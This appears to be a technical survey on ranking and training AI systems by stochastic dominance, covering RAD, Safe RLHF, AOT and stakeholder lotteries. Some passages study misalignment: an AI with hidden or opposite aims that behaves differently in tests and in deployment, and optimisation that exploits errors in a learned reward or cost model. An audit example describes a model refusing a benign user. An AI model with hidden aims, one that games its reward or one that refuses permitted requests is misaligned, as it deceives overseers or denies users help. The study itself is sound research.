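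Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot can't be expected to do well unless its prior includes something close to the true reward function. If its only information about terrain were colour values, for example, probably none of the simple reward functions they consider would express what the designer wants. Their lava experiment gives some grounds for hope, though, because nobody had to name lava in advance as long as the sensor readings contained some trace of it. Evaluators should therefore keep full transcripts and records of what users did afterwards, as well as the scores.

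Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) found conditions under which strongly optimising any measure that omits something people value ends in catastrophe. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) builds on this result and shows that including everything people value is not enough either. In its example, an AI system whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction runs a restaurant. It might still buy the cheapest ingredients and give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

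The restaurant system assigns higher value to more of each attribute, as its owners do, but it trades the attributes off at a different rate. Cross and colleagues consider outcomes at which no attribute can improve without another getting worse. They prove that some value function that increases in every attribute would push the world towards whichever of these outcomes people like least. They do not show that training is likely to produce such a function.

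If the chooser has measured all the right attributes, the stakeholders' true utility function is one of the increasing functions of those attributes. The chooser can then safely rank one system above another if it dominates across all of these functions, but can't safely pick one function and optimise it, because that function may not be the true one.

Errors in a score also matter less when it is used to choose from a short list than when it is optimised. Afrin and Shihab give an upper limit on how much the winning option's score is expected to overstate its quality, assuming that very large errors are rare. The limit is proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of options, so it is about 2.5 times as high for 1,000 options as for three.

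### When the AI's objective is the unknown

An outcome distribution estimated from tests applies to real use only if the system behaves the same way in both, and a system with hidden aims might not. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies a designer who knows exactly what they want but doesn't know whether the AI's objective is the same or the opposite.

In the paper's main example, a designer decides which patients to treat. Treating a patient is worth 1 if it helps them and −1 if it harms them, and not treating is worth 0. The treatment would help 4/9 of patients and harm the rest, so without further information it is best to treat nobody. An AI system could use detailed patient data to pick out those who would benefit. The designer can't check the system's reasoning but can set the share of patients it treats.

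Suppose the designer sets the share of patients treated at 4/9 and the data could reveal exactly who would benefit. An aligned AI then treats only patients who would benefit and gains 4/9 per patient in the population, while a misaligned AI treats only patients whom the treatment harms and loses 4/9. Lowering the share reduces the possible gain and the possible loss equally, so the frontier (the set of undominated pairs of worst-case and best-case payoffs) is a straight line with slope −1. Fudenberg and Liang prove that this holds for any success rate and any mix of patient groups. A designer who gives the worst case more than half the weight, or who follows the maximin rule, should not use the AI on these terms.

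Restricting the AI's information gives the designer a better trade-off. Suppose the designer provides only data that can show a patient is certain to benefit but can never show that a patient's chance of benefiting is below 1/3. The designer also lowers the share treated to 1/6. In the worst case, a third of the treated patients still benefit. With a weight of 5/8 on the worst case and 3/8 on the best, the options compare as follows:

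| Design | Worst case | Best case | Weighted payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrestricted data, treat 4/9 | −4/9 | 4/9 | −1/9 |
| Restricted data, treat 1/6 | −1/18 | 1/6 | 1/36 |

Each unit of possible loss now comes with three units of possible gain instead of one. The best restriction is always one-sided. For patients the treatment is unlikely to help, the designer lets the data identify clear benefit but limits how clearly they can identify harm. For patients it is likely to help, the designer does the reverse. A designer who becomes more cautious should first withdraw the AI from the groups where the right decision is already fairly clear. If the groups have success rates of 10%, 70% and 4/9, the designer should withdraw it in that order.

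The restricted design still doesn't dominate treating nobody, because its worst case is below zero. It also requires knowing how much the data can reveal, which is hard when the data include scans or doctors' notes, where a capable AI may find patterns nobody expected. The theoretical model also assumes that the AI's objective is either exactly the designer's or exactly the opposite, while most real cases probably lie in between. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) considers such cases and concludes that handing over every decision requires near-perfect alignment. But delegating particular kinds of problem can be reasonable even with moderate misalignment, if the AI is sufficiently more accurate than the person or can do enough that the person can't.

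## Training a model to dominate a reference model

A developer can also use dominance during training by adjusting a copy of a reference model until the copy's outcomes dominate the original's. The usual alternative is Safe RLHF (safe reinforcement learning from human feedback), which trains a language model to be helpful while keeping its average harm below a limit.

A model can meet a limit on average harm and still often cause serious harm. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove in *Beyond Average Safety* that a model whose average harm stays below 1 can cause harm above 5 in almost 20% of cases, as long as it causes none in the rest. *BCPPO* (2026) reports a milder version in simulated control tasks, where 18 of 175 trained policies met the limit on average cost but exceeded it when cost was averaged over only their worst cases.

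### Why dominance is hard to optimise

Training a model requires a number to optimize, and dominance doesn't provide one. Among System A (4 or 6 with equal chance), System B (2 or 8 with equal chance) and System C (8 with probability 0.99, otherwise 0), no system dominates both of the others, so there is no best one to aim for. Cen and colleagues prove that an undominated model exists under mild conditions, but there may be many such models.

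Dai, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Optimize with Stochastic Dominance Constraints*, use dominance as a constraint instead. The developer maximises an ordinary objective, such as the mean, among models that dominate a fixed reference. The quantity to maximise is

objective + E u(new model) − E u(reference)

where u is whichever function in the utility class makes the total smallest. At each step, training finds the utility function that most favours the reference and adjusts the model to satisfy it.

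Cen and colleagues object that a fixed reference can leave the developer with a dominated model. For example, if the reference always scores 2, A and B both dominate it. Both also have a mean of 5, so the developer might end up with B even though A dominates B at second order. Cen and colleagues instead search for a model whose mean shortfall is lower than the current reference's by a set margin at every target in a chosen range, make that model the new reference, and repeat until they can't find another improvement.

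The result depends on the range of targets. If the range is 3 to 7, the method won't move from A to C, because C's mean shortfall at a target of 3 is 0.03 and A's is zero. If the range is 5 to 7, C does better at every target, so the method can move to it. A developer who leaves out low targets to make training easier may therefore miss the failures that matter.

In a game where the shortest route to the goal runs along a cliff, the method earned about the same average return as ordinary training (0.484 against 0.479), and its mean shortfall was consistently lower. On CIFAR-10, a standard image-recognition test, its model was slightly less accurate (91.2% against 91.4%) but had a lower average loss (0.293 against 0.339).

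### Adding up quantile gaps

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* introduces Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which applies first-order dominance to the harm done by a language model's replies. Harm is a cost, so lower is better, and the new model dominates the reference if its cost is no higher at any quantile. Two totals describe the comparison:

- The improvement, G = ∫ (Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q))₊ dq, adds up the gaps where the new model costs less.
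- The worsening, W = ∫ (Q_new(q) − Q_ref(q))₊ dq, adds up the gaps where it costs more.

The new model dominates the reference exactly when W is zero. G − W is the fall in average cost. If cost is 8 minus the score and model A is the reference, model C has G = 2.96 and W = 0.04.

The violation ratios used in testing divide W, or a squared version of it, by the total difference. RAD's constraint uses only the other total, G, which must be at least some amount κ.

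### How RAD trains a language model

1. *Reference model.* The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to follow instructions. The result served as both the reference and the starting point.
2. *Reward and cost models.* They trained two scoring models on BeaverTails, a data set of paired replies with separate judgements of which is more helpful and which is more harmful. The reward model scores helpfulness and the cost model scores harm.
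3. *Quantiles.* At each step, the model in training writes replies to a batch of prompts. The cost model scores them, and the sorted costs give estimates of the quantiles.
4. *Optimal transport.* G is the smallest total penalty for matching the new model's costs with the reference's, where matching a new cost x with a reference cost y carries a penalty of (y − x)₊. Matching in sorted order achieves this minimum. The researchers add a smoothing term, as Rioux and colleagues did for testing, so that G has a well-behaved derivative with respect to each quantile.
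5. *Policy gradient.* Training makes a reply more or less likely according to its helpfulness reward, minus a penalty for departing from the reference model, plus λ times a safety bonus.
6. *Adjusting λ.* The weight λ rises while G is below κ and falls once G is above it.

Apart from the smoothing, a reply's safety bonus is the share of cost quantiles that are at or above the reply's cost and at which the new model already beats the reference. Suppose there are ten quantiles and the new model beats the reference at the lowest nine. A reply with a cost below all ten earns 0.9, and one with a cost between the fifth and sixth earns 0.4. A reply with a cost above the ninth earns 0, however high its cost.

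The bonus is insensitive to the size of a cost partly because RAD leaves a term out of the exact formula. That formula divides each quantile's contribution by the density of costs there, which is hard to estimate. If RAD included the density and the new model were ahead at every quantile, the bonus would be a constant minus the reply's cost, just as with a penalty on average cost. Without the density, the bonus depends only on how the reply's cost ranks among those of the model's own replies. Omitting it weakens the training signal most in the tail, where the density is lowest.

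### Weights for different attitudes to the tail

RAD can also give some quantiles more weight than others. If w(q) is the weight on quantile q, the weighted average cost ∫ w(q)·Q(q) dq is called a spectral risk measure if the weights are never negative, never fall as costs rise, and average 1. The mean and the tail average are examples. The weights w(q) = 2q correspond to the cautious person with r(p) = p² in the earlier discussion of rank-dependent utility, if that person's utility function is linear.

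Here is how five of the weightings in RAD's experiments would rank A and C if a failure by C had a cost other than 8:

| Weights | Weight on the worst 1% | C has the lower risk if a failure costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (average cost) | 1% | 300 |
| Linear, 2q | 2% | 176 |
| Power, 3q² | 3% | 126 |
| Exponential, with rate 3 | 3% | 117 |
| Worst 10% only | 10% | 40 |

Even the most cautious of these gives only a tenth of the weight to failures that happen once in a hundred replies. Concentrating further on the tail makes training inefficient because, as *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out, a simple method that learns only from the worst few per cent of outputs discards the rest.

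RAD trains a separate model for each weighting, so the developer has to choose an attitude to risk for the users. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, instead train one model over a range of tail shares and let the user pick the share when using it. Their model performed nearly as well as models trained for single shares. Setting the share through the model's parameters worked more reliably than describing it in the prompt. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, rank a fixed model's candidate replies by reward minus λ times cost, which avoids retraining. But they choose λ to meet a limit on average cost, so their method lacks RAD's control over the tail.

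### Results against Safe RLHF

The researchers compared seven versions of RAD with Safe RLHF, training each three times with the same reward and cost models. On BeaverTails test prompts, the cost model classified 55% of the reference model's replies and 93% of Safe RLHF's as safe. On HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, GPT-4o-mini judged which of two models' replies was less harmful.

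| RAD version | Safe replies, BeaverTails | Wins against Safe RLHF, HarmBench | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| 90% quantile | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| Worst 10% | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Linear | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| Wang (another tail-heavy weighting) | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |
| Power | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| Exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

The remaining HarmBench comparisons were ties. Every version beat the reference model, winning 67–77% of comparisons. The results against Safe RLHF were less clear, and some varied a lot between runs. The standard deviation of the safe share was 5 points for the uniform version and 10 for the 90% quantile version.

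*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* describes RAD's models as consistently safer than the baselines, but two of the seven had a smaller share of safe replies than Safe RLHF. One of the two was the uniform version, which most directly shows the effect of replacing a limit on average cost with RAD's constraint. It did no better than Safe RLHF on either test. The gains came from versions that put more weight on high costs. A plain limit on the tail average might have produced the same gains, but the experiments don't include that comparison.

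The extra safety sometimes made the model less helpful. The versions based on the 90% quantile, the worst 10% and linear weights got lower helpfulness scores from the reward model than Safe RLHF did, while the others scored about the same as Safe RLHF.

### What the constraint guarantees

RAD sets a minimum for the improvement, G, but no limit on the worsening, W, so a model can satisfy the constraint without dominating the reference. For example, with A as the reference and κ = 2, C satisfies the constraint because its G is 2.96, even though its worst 1% of outcomes are worse than any of A's.

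C still passes if the cost of a failure rises from 8 to 1,008. Its average cost is then 10.08, compared with A's 3, but G is still 2.96 because G leaves out every quantile at which the new model is worse. Safe RLHF with an equivalent limit, an average cost of at most 1, would reject C. Weighting only the worst 10% would not, since C's weighted improvement is then 3.6.

Training puts some pressure on such a model to change, because a failure gets a smaller safety bonus than a harmless reply. But this pressure fades once G exceeds κ, because λ then falls.

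The paper proves that the spectral risk falls by at least κ − W, where κ and W are totals weighted in the same way. The full reduction of κ is therefore guaranteed only "provided reverse violations vanish", meaning that W is zero and the new model already dominates the reference. The researchers say that W typically approaches zero near the end of training, but they report no measurements of it.

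Their dominance tables give only the difference G − W, which with uniform weights is proportional to the fall in average cost. The difference could be positive because a model improves at every quantile, or because it improves a lot at most quantiles and gets much worse at a few. The tables show that the tail-weighted models had lower spectral risk than the reference, but not that any of them dominated it.

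The tables rule out dominance in one case. The version trained on the worst 10% had a better tail average than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost. Neither model dominates the other, because a dominating model must do at least as well on both measures.

A developer who wants dominance should limit W directly. Dai and colleagues' constraint does this by penalising the model at any score where the reference does better. A developer who only wants lower spectral risk can limit G − W.

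Even a model with W equal to zero may be worse on some prompts, because RAD pools the costs from all prompts into one distribution. If the cost rises from 1 to 3 on half the prompts and falls from 3 to 1 on the other half, the pooled distribution is unchanged. Entesari and Fazlyab instead compare the two models prompt by prompt. They limit the share of safety prompts on which the probability of a known safe reply falls by more than a set amount, and in their main experiments the limit is 5%. Their method would detect the prompts that got worse in this example if the probability of the safe replies also fell enough on those prompts. The limit treats all drops beyond the set amount equally, but in training they replace it with a stricter condition that gives larger drops more weight, so the method also restrains the most severe drops.

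### Dominance between likelihood ratios

Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, use the same mathematics for a different purpose. Their method, Alignment via Optimal Transport (AOT), starts from a data set of replies that people preferred and replies that they rejected. For each reply, it calculates

log (probability under the new model / probability under the reference model)

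and trains the model until the distribution of this quantity for preferred replies dominates the distribution for rejected ones. Another version, for paired replies, compares how strongly the new model and the reference favour the preferred reply in each pair.

Sorting makes the training loss easy to compute. Suppose the log ratios of three preferred replies are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and those of the rejected replies to the same prompts are 0.3, 0.6 and −0.1. On the first prompt, training raised the rejected reply's probability by a larger factor than the preferred reply's. But the sorted values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 for the preferred replies and −0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the rejected ones, so the preferred replies dominate. AOT adds a penalty for each sorted pair that is in the wrong order or too close together. It therefore acts on W, the side that RAD's constraint leaves out. Melnyk and colleagues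 proved that the expected excess violation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n samples.

AOT raised the AlpacaEval score of Merlinite-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, from 17.1% to 31.3%. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers. Direct preference optimisation, a common method that compares replies one pair at a time, reached 27.4%. The methods scored similarly on six other benchmarks.

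These results concern general answer quality. Dominance in AOT is defined on likelihood ratios, which stakeholders' welfare doesn't depend on. A preferred reply may become a hundred times more likely and still be so improbable that no user will ever see it, while the model gives harmful replies that are not in the data at all. A chooser therefore can't conclude from AOT's dominance that everyone with a utility function in some class would prefer the new model.

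### When the cost model is wrong

RAD's costs are a learned model's estimates of harm. If that model mistakenly assigns a cost of 0 to C's failures, C's estimated cost is 0 every time, so C seems to dominate A. No choice of quantile weights can reveal the mistake.

Putting more weight on the tail makes the result more sensitive to errors in the cost model. If the model is off by one point per reply on average, its estimate of the average cost is off by at most one point. But its estimate of the average over the worst 10% of replies can be off by 10 points, and over the worst 1% by 100 points, because all the error may fall on those replies.

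Training can also steer a model towards the cost model's errors. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that when developers train against a flawed reward model, the damage comes mainly from its errors on the replies it scores highest. For a cost model, the equivalent replies are those it scores as least harmful. RAD's tail weights instead emphasise the replies that the cost model already scores as most harmful. A low prediction error is not much reassurance either, since it need not lead to a good result after optimisation (*CriticHack*, 2026).

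A learned score may also understate extremes. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports that the scores of common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, meaning that extreme values are very rare. If cost models behave similarly while a few replies cause most of the actual harm, the estimated tail will be much lighter than the true one.

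Costs are also hard to compare across prompts, because human judgements of which of two replies is more harmful determine only the difference in cost between replies to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the cost of every reply to one prompt would fit those judgements equally well, but it would change the pooled quantiles. Developers need other information, such as labels marking each reply as safe or unsafe, to put the costs for all prompts on one scale.

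In RAD's experiments, the cost model that guided training also judged the BeaverTails replies, so that test could not reveal the cost model's errors. GPT-4o-mini, a more independent judge, compared replies on HarmBench, where the version trained on the worst 10% won only slightly more often than it lost against Safe RLHF (28.6% to 24.9%). But a win counts the same whether the losing reply was mildly rude or dangerous, so the comparison provides little evidence about the tail. A better check would be to measure W on new prompts with a scorer not used in training, and to have people read a sample of the replies that the cost model rated harmless.

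## Stakeholders who disagree about acceptable harm

Dominance works the same way for many stakeholders who disagree as for one whose preferences are unknown, as long as they all face the same distribution of outcomes. But a system may serve some people well and others badly, and then comparing overall distributions can be misleading.

### When people receive different outcomes

Suppose a medical chatbot always scores 8 for English speakers and 2 for Spanish speakers, and each group makes up half of its users. Its pooled results match System B's (2 or 8 with equal chance). System A gives every user 4 or 6 with equal chance, so it dominates the chatbot at second order on the pooled results. But if users prefer higher scores, every English speaker prefers the chatbot and every Spanish speaker prefers A. The pooled ranking is right only for someone who has an equal chance of belonging to either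 group and doesn't yet know which.

Pooling scores across groups can hide one group's losses. Suppose half of the users are English speakers, who each get a score of 8, and half are Spanish speakers, who each get a 2. If an update swaps the two groups' scores, the pooled distribution stays the same, although each English speaker has lost 6 points. If the update instead gives Spanish speakers 9 and English speakers 3, the new pooled distribution first-order stochastically dominates the old one, although each English speaker has lost 5 points.

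Evaluators can avoid this by testing for dominance within each group, as they can for each type of request. Someone still has to decide which groups to separate, and people within each group may still fare differently.

An overall safety score averages over differences in how a model treats demographic groups. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of language models, found that models protect some groups from harmful replies much better than others, and that the gap is often wider in smaller and regionally specialised models than in frontier ones. In one example, a DeepSeek model agreed to describe mentally ill people in three insulting words. In another, a version of Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who was proud to be Jewish.

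### How far people differ over harm and refusal

People also disagree when they judge the same material. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system on a scale from 0 to 100. The raters disagreed most about requests of medium to high harmfulness, such as one asking which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents.

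Raters who had encountered more toxicity online gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. But personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when traits could interact, while features of the requests explained 27%. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation was between requests, which limits how much traits could explain. Even so, a chooser can't infer much about one stakeholder's tolerance for harm from demographic data. The researchers chose borderline requests, so people presumably disagree less about ordinary ones. The ratings also don't measure how many needless refusals anyone would accept to prevent one harmful reply.

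The best evidence on the replies themselves comes from a data set that OpenAI released. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four replies to each of a set of value-laden prompts and rated criteria for a good reply. Some criteria contradicted each other. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include the relevant Islamic context.

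Such disagreement doesn't always prevent a choice. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy et al., 2026) analysed 319 cases from this data set, in which participants could flag replies as unacceptable. In 175 of them, at least one of the four replies was acceptable to everyone who judged it. This probably overestimates agreement, because flagging was optional and a larger panel would have produced more objections.

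How bad a refusal is depends partly on how the system refuses. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), users reacted worst to refusals without an explanation, better to refusals with one, and best to partial answers. A developer might therefore reduce some conflicts by changing how the system refuses rather than how often. But people may disagree about which form is best. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports differences between demographic groups over whether a model should redirect the user, refuse directly or give practical advice when the stakes are high. For some groups, though, the apparent differences were often only differences in the rules people applied, which led to the same judgements.

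### Unanimous preference and unanimous acceptance

If every stakeholder prefers X to Y, the chooser can discard Y without comparing one person's gains with another's losses. This is dominance again, and it leaves many pairs of systems unranked. A chooser who needs to deploy a system can instead look for one that everyone finds good enough.

Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, study this weaker kind of agreement. Each stakeholder accepts a proposal if its expected utility reaches their threshold, which might be the value they place on the system already in use. Whether a stakeholder accepts doesn't depend on how their utilities are scaled, so the chooser doesn't need a common scale for different people. But one sufficiently demanding stakeholder can rule out every candidate.

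### Mixing two versions of a chatbot

A lottery over systems can sometimes satisfy stakeholders who would reject each system alone. The developer deploys several versions at once and sends each request to one of them at random, with fixed probabilities. Teh and Goldberg illustrate this with the strict and lenient chatbots from the beginning of this discussion. The strict version answers 0.2% of risky prompts harmfully and refuses 12% of harmless requests, while the lenient version has rates of 1% and 2%. If a share s of requests goes to the strict version, the mixture's rates are (1 − 0.8s)% and (2 + 10s)%, so each limit becomes a limit on s:

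| Stakeholder | Limit | Share that can go to the strict version |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team | at most 0.5% harmful replies | at least 62.5% |
| Hospital | at most 9% refusals | at most 70% |
| Regulator | at most 0.3% harmful replies | at least 87.5% |

Sending two thirds of requests to the strict version gives rates of about 0.47% and 8.7%, which satisfies both the safety team and the hospital. Neither version alone satisfies both. No mixture satisfies the regulator as well, because the hospital accepts at most 70% of requests going to the strict version and the regulator requires at least 87.5%.

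Mixing helps here only because the stakeholders have fixed limits. Someone who simply adds up the costs of errors never needs a mixture.

### When someone has to be disappointed

The developer still has to deploy something, and some stakeholders may reject keeping the current system. Teh and Goldberg propose choosing the mixture that the fewest stakeholders reject. In the example this leaves a tie, because the developer can choose a mixture that only the regulator rejects or one that only the hospital rejects.

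Counting rejections ignores how badly the mixture misses a limit. Teh and Goldberg (2026), in *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, therefore measure how far the mixture would have to move to reach each stakeholder's limit. They combine these distances with a power mean, which raises each to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and a larger p puts more weight on the largest violation. For the chatbot, any p above 1 selects the point halfway between the hospital's limit and the regulator's:

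| Share sent to the strict version | Harmful replies | Refusals | Rejected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.44% | 9% | regulator |
| 78.75% | 0.37% | 9.9% | regulator and hospital |
| 87.5% | 0.30% | 10.75% | hospital |

The largest violation is smallest at the halfway point, but two stakeholders reject that point instead of one. In a simulation with three groups of stakeholders, switching from p = 1 to minimizing only the largest violation reduced that violation from 0.391 to 0.225 but raised the average violation from 0.047 to 0.066.

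Treating equal distances as equally serious sets an exchange rate between harmful replies and refusals, even though the distances look neutral. If one request in a hundred is risky, one harmful reply counts as much as about 1,240 refusals, because the strict version adds that many refusals for each harmful reply it prevents. This rate comes from the two versions that happen to be available, and no stakeholder chose it.

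Choosing the halfway point also rewards exaggeration. If the hospital falsely claimed that its limit was 5% refusals instead of 9%, the halfway point would move to 58.75% strict, where the refusal rate is about 7.9%. The hospital would get fewer refusals than its true limit allows, at the expense of the safety team and the regulator.

Teh and Goldberg advise treating safety requirements that must hold without exception as constraints rather than trading them off. If the regulator's cap is law, the developer must send at least 87.5% of requests to the strict version, and exactly 87.5% is the least bad option for the hospital. This approach seems right when harmful replies can injure people who had no part in the negotiation. But the stakeholders will then argue about which requirements should be constraints, and each has a reason to claim that its own should be.

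### Learning the limits from yes-or-no answers

The developer may not know any of these limits and may only be able to ask whether a stakeholder accepts a proposed mixture. Researchers call this a membership query because the developer is asking whether the mixture belongs to the set the stakeholder accepts.

A developer can find the hospital's limit by repeated halving. The hospital accepts the lenient version and rejects the strict one, so its limit lies between them. It accepts a mixture that is 50% strict, rejects one that is 75% strict, and accepts one that is 62.5% strict. Seven such questions locate the limit to within one percentage point. When there are more than two versions, Choo and colleagues run a similar search between selected pairs, each with one accepted and one rejected version. The points where the answer changes normally determine which mixtures the stakeholder accepts.

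For many stakeholders, their method proceeds as follows:

1. Propose a mixture and ask the stakeholders in turn whether they accept it.
2. If someone rejects it, learn that person's limit by halving.
3. Propose a new mixture that meets every limit learned so far, and ask again.
4. Stop when everyone accepts, or when the known limits contradict each other.

For the chatbot, the hospital's and regulator's limits are enough to prove that no mixture would satisfy all three stakeholders, so the developer doesn't need to learn the safety team's limits. Searching further for a mixture is therefore pointless, and the developer needs a better version. One that gave harmful replies to 0.3% of risky prompts and refused 9% of harmless requests would satisfy all three.

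### Why it matters who is asked

Unanimity requires asking everyone, because anyone left out might reject the proposal. A developer with a million customers can't do that. Many companies consult the same internal teams and large customers each time, but Teh and Goldberg prove that consulting such a panel gives no guarantee that anyone else will accept the result. If the developer asks K of n stakeholders without selecting them at random, n − K more stakeholders may reject the chosen mixture than would reject the best one, however many questions the developer asks.

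Their argument needs three versions. Suppose everyone on the panel accepts version 1, version 2 and any mixture of the two, but rejects anything that includes version 3. The developer chooses one of the options the panel accepts. If that choice is version 1 alone, everyone outside the panel might accept only version 2. If it is any other option, they might accept only version 1. In both cases, everyone outside the panel rejects the choice, though another version would have satisfied everybody.

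Choosing the panel at random prevents this, because the people asked then tend to resemble the rest. The sample size needed for a given error rate doesn't depend on the size of the population. In simulations with 500 stakeholders and three versions, a random sample of 120 led to a mixture that averaged fewer than ten rejections above the best possible mixture. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker. With two versions, it takes a sample of about 200,000 to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the excess rejections are at most 10% of the population.

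Random selection protects stakeholders as a whole, but it may fail a particular minority. A sample of 120 has about a 30% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population. Even if the sample includes a member, a rule that counts rejections will favor a larger group whenever the two conflict. A developer worried about a small group should sample it separately.

The mixture with the fewest rejections is also hard to compute. Teh and Goldberg show that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always get arbitrarily close to the minimum, even when the developer knows every limit. The difficulty comes from having many versions to mix, and an exact solution is feasible when there are only a handful.

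### What an average rate leaves out

The method assumes that each stakeholder judges a mixture by an average, such as a rate of harmful replies or an expected utility. This assumption can hold for someone who dreads a rare catastrophe, because their utility function can include that dread. But a stakeholder who limits the unweighted rate of harmful replies counts a rude reply and a lethal one equally.

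Requirements on the tail don't fit Teh and Goldberg's model at all. System A and System C (8 with probability 0.99, otherwise 0) both average 4 over their worst 2% of outcomes. In an equal mixture of the two, the worst 2% consists of 0.5% at 0 and 1.5% at 4, so the tail average is only 3. A stakeholder who requires a tail average of at least 4 would accept each system alone but reject the mixture, which can't happen in the model.

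Requiring the mixture to dominate the current system at second order is easier to accommodate. Each capped average of a mixture is an average of the versions' capped averages, so this requirement is a set of limits, one for each cap. The developer can treat each limit as if it came from a different stakeholder and look for a mixture that they all accept.

Average rates also don't show who receives the harm. Suppose the hospital accounts for 10% of all requests, and the developer gives it the lenient version and everyone else the strict one. If the share of risky prompts is the same everywhere, the overall rate of harmful replies is 0.28%, which meets the regulator's cap. The hospital's refusal rate is only 2%. All three stakeholders would accept this if they judged harm by the overall rate, but the hospital's patients would receive harmful replies to 1% of their risky prompts, five times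 the rate elsewhere.

Separate versions make more sense when the person who chooses the version also bears the risk. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) train families of models that weight two objectives differently, so that a stakeholder can pick a compromise. On one data set with human ratings, every model improved both helpfulness and correctness, so there was no need to choose between them. Helpfulness and brevity favoured different replies in 77% of comparisons, and in the main experiment no model improved both. On another data set, rated by GPT-4, a similar check before training wrongly predicted that the objectives would improve together. Long, repetitive replies had distorted the scores, so some apparent conflicts between values may be faults in measurement.

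### Training a model to improve for everyone

During training, a developer can also look for changes that every stakeholder welcomes. Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization*, start from an existing model and people's rankings of its outputs. For each person, they require the new model to have at least as high an expected reward as the old one under every reward function that agrees with that person's ranking. This is first-order dominance with the person's ranking as the scale.

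Their method, SDPO, moves probability from one output to another only if every ranker likes the second at least as much. Suppose a model gives four kinds of reply equally often, and two people rank them from best to worst:

| Place | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | full answer | explained refusal |
| 2 | answer with a warning | bare refusal |
| 3 | explained refusal | answer with a warning |
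| 4 | bare refusal | full answer |

The stakeholders agree that an explained refusal is better than a bare one, so the method replaces every bare refusal with an explained one. They disagree about every change to how often the system answers and about whether to add warnings, so the method leaves everything else unchanged.

The experiment used a small simulated task in which a robot moves from one point to another. Both rankers preferred short paths, but one wanted the robot to avoid certain grey regions and the other didn't care. The improvements below are in standard deviations of the initial model's reward:

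| Method | Ranker 1 | Ranker 2 | Equal mixture of both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a weighted sum of the true rewards | +0.84 | −0.40 | +0.55 |
| Self-play preference optimisation | +1.80 | −0.22 | +1.77 |
| SDPO | +0.62 | +0.44 | +1.09 |

Only SDPO improved the result for both rankers. Farajzadeh and colleagues also tried to match 100 new paths one to one with 100 old ones so that the ranker preferred the new path in each pair. With SDPO, they matched 100% of the paths for Ranker 1 and 98.8% for Ranker 2. With self-play, they matched 100% for Ranker 1 but only 41% for Ranker 2. But self-play did better on the equal mixture of rewards, so someone who cared only about that mixture would choose it and accept Ranker 2's loss.

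Results from two rankers on one simple task are weak evidence about language models with millions of users. Changes that everyone welcomes become rarer as the number of people grows. If ten people's rankings were unrelated, they would all agree on which of two outputs is better in only one of every 512 comparisons, on average. Real rankings are more alike, but a few people who disagree with the rest can still block almost every change.

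Requiring improvement for everyone also protects whoever the existing model favours. In the example of English and Spanish speakers, replacing the uneven chatbot with System A would make English speakers worse off, so the rule forbids it. If System A were already in use, the rule would forbid replacing it with the uneven chatbot.

### Weighted sums

Most alternatives to unanimity let some people's gains outweigh other people's losses. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) justifies using a weighted sum for this by citing a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi proved that society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities if both its preferences and each person's satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and if society is indifferent between two options whenever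 everyone in it is.

The theorem does not determine the weights. If utilities equal scores, the uneven chatbot gives English speakers 3 points more on average than System A does, and Spanish speakers 3 points less. With equal weights the two systems tie, and any extra weight on one group favors the system that serves that group better. Rescaling one group's utilities has the same effect as changing its weight. The same scaling problem arose when averaging over one person's possible utility functions, but here the choice of scale can favor one group of people over another.

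Many people also object that a weighted sum leaves out fairness. With equal weights, giving the 8s to English speakers for certain is as good as tossing a coin to decide which group gets them. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that the coin toss is fairer, and that society may reasonably prefer it even though the expected total is the same. Someone who agrees with Diamond rejects the axiom that makes society's preferences linear in probabilities.

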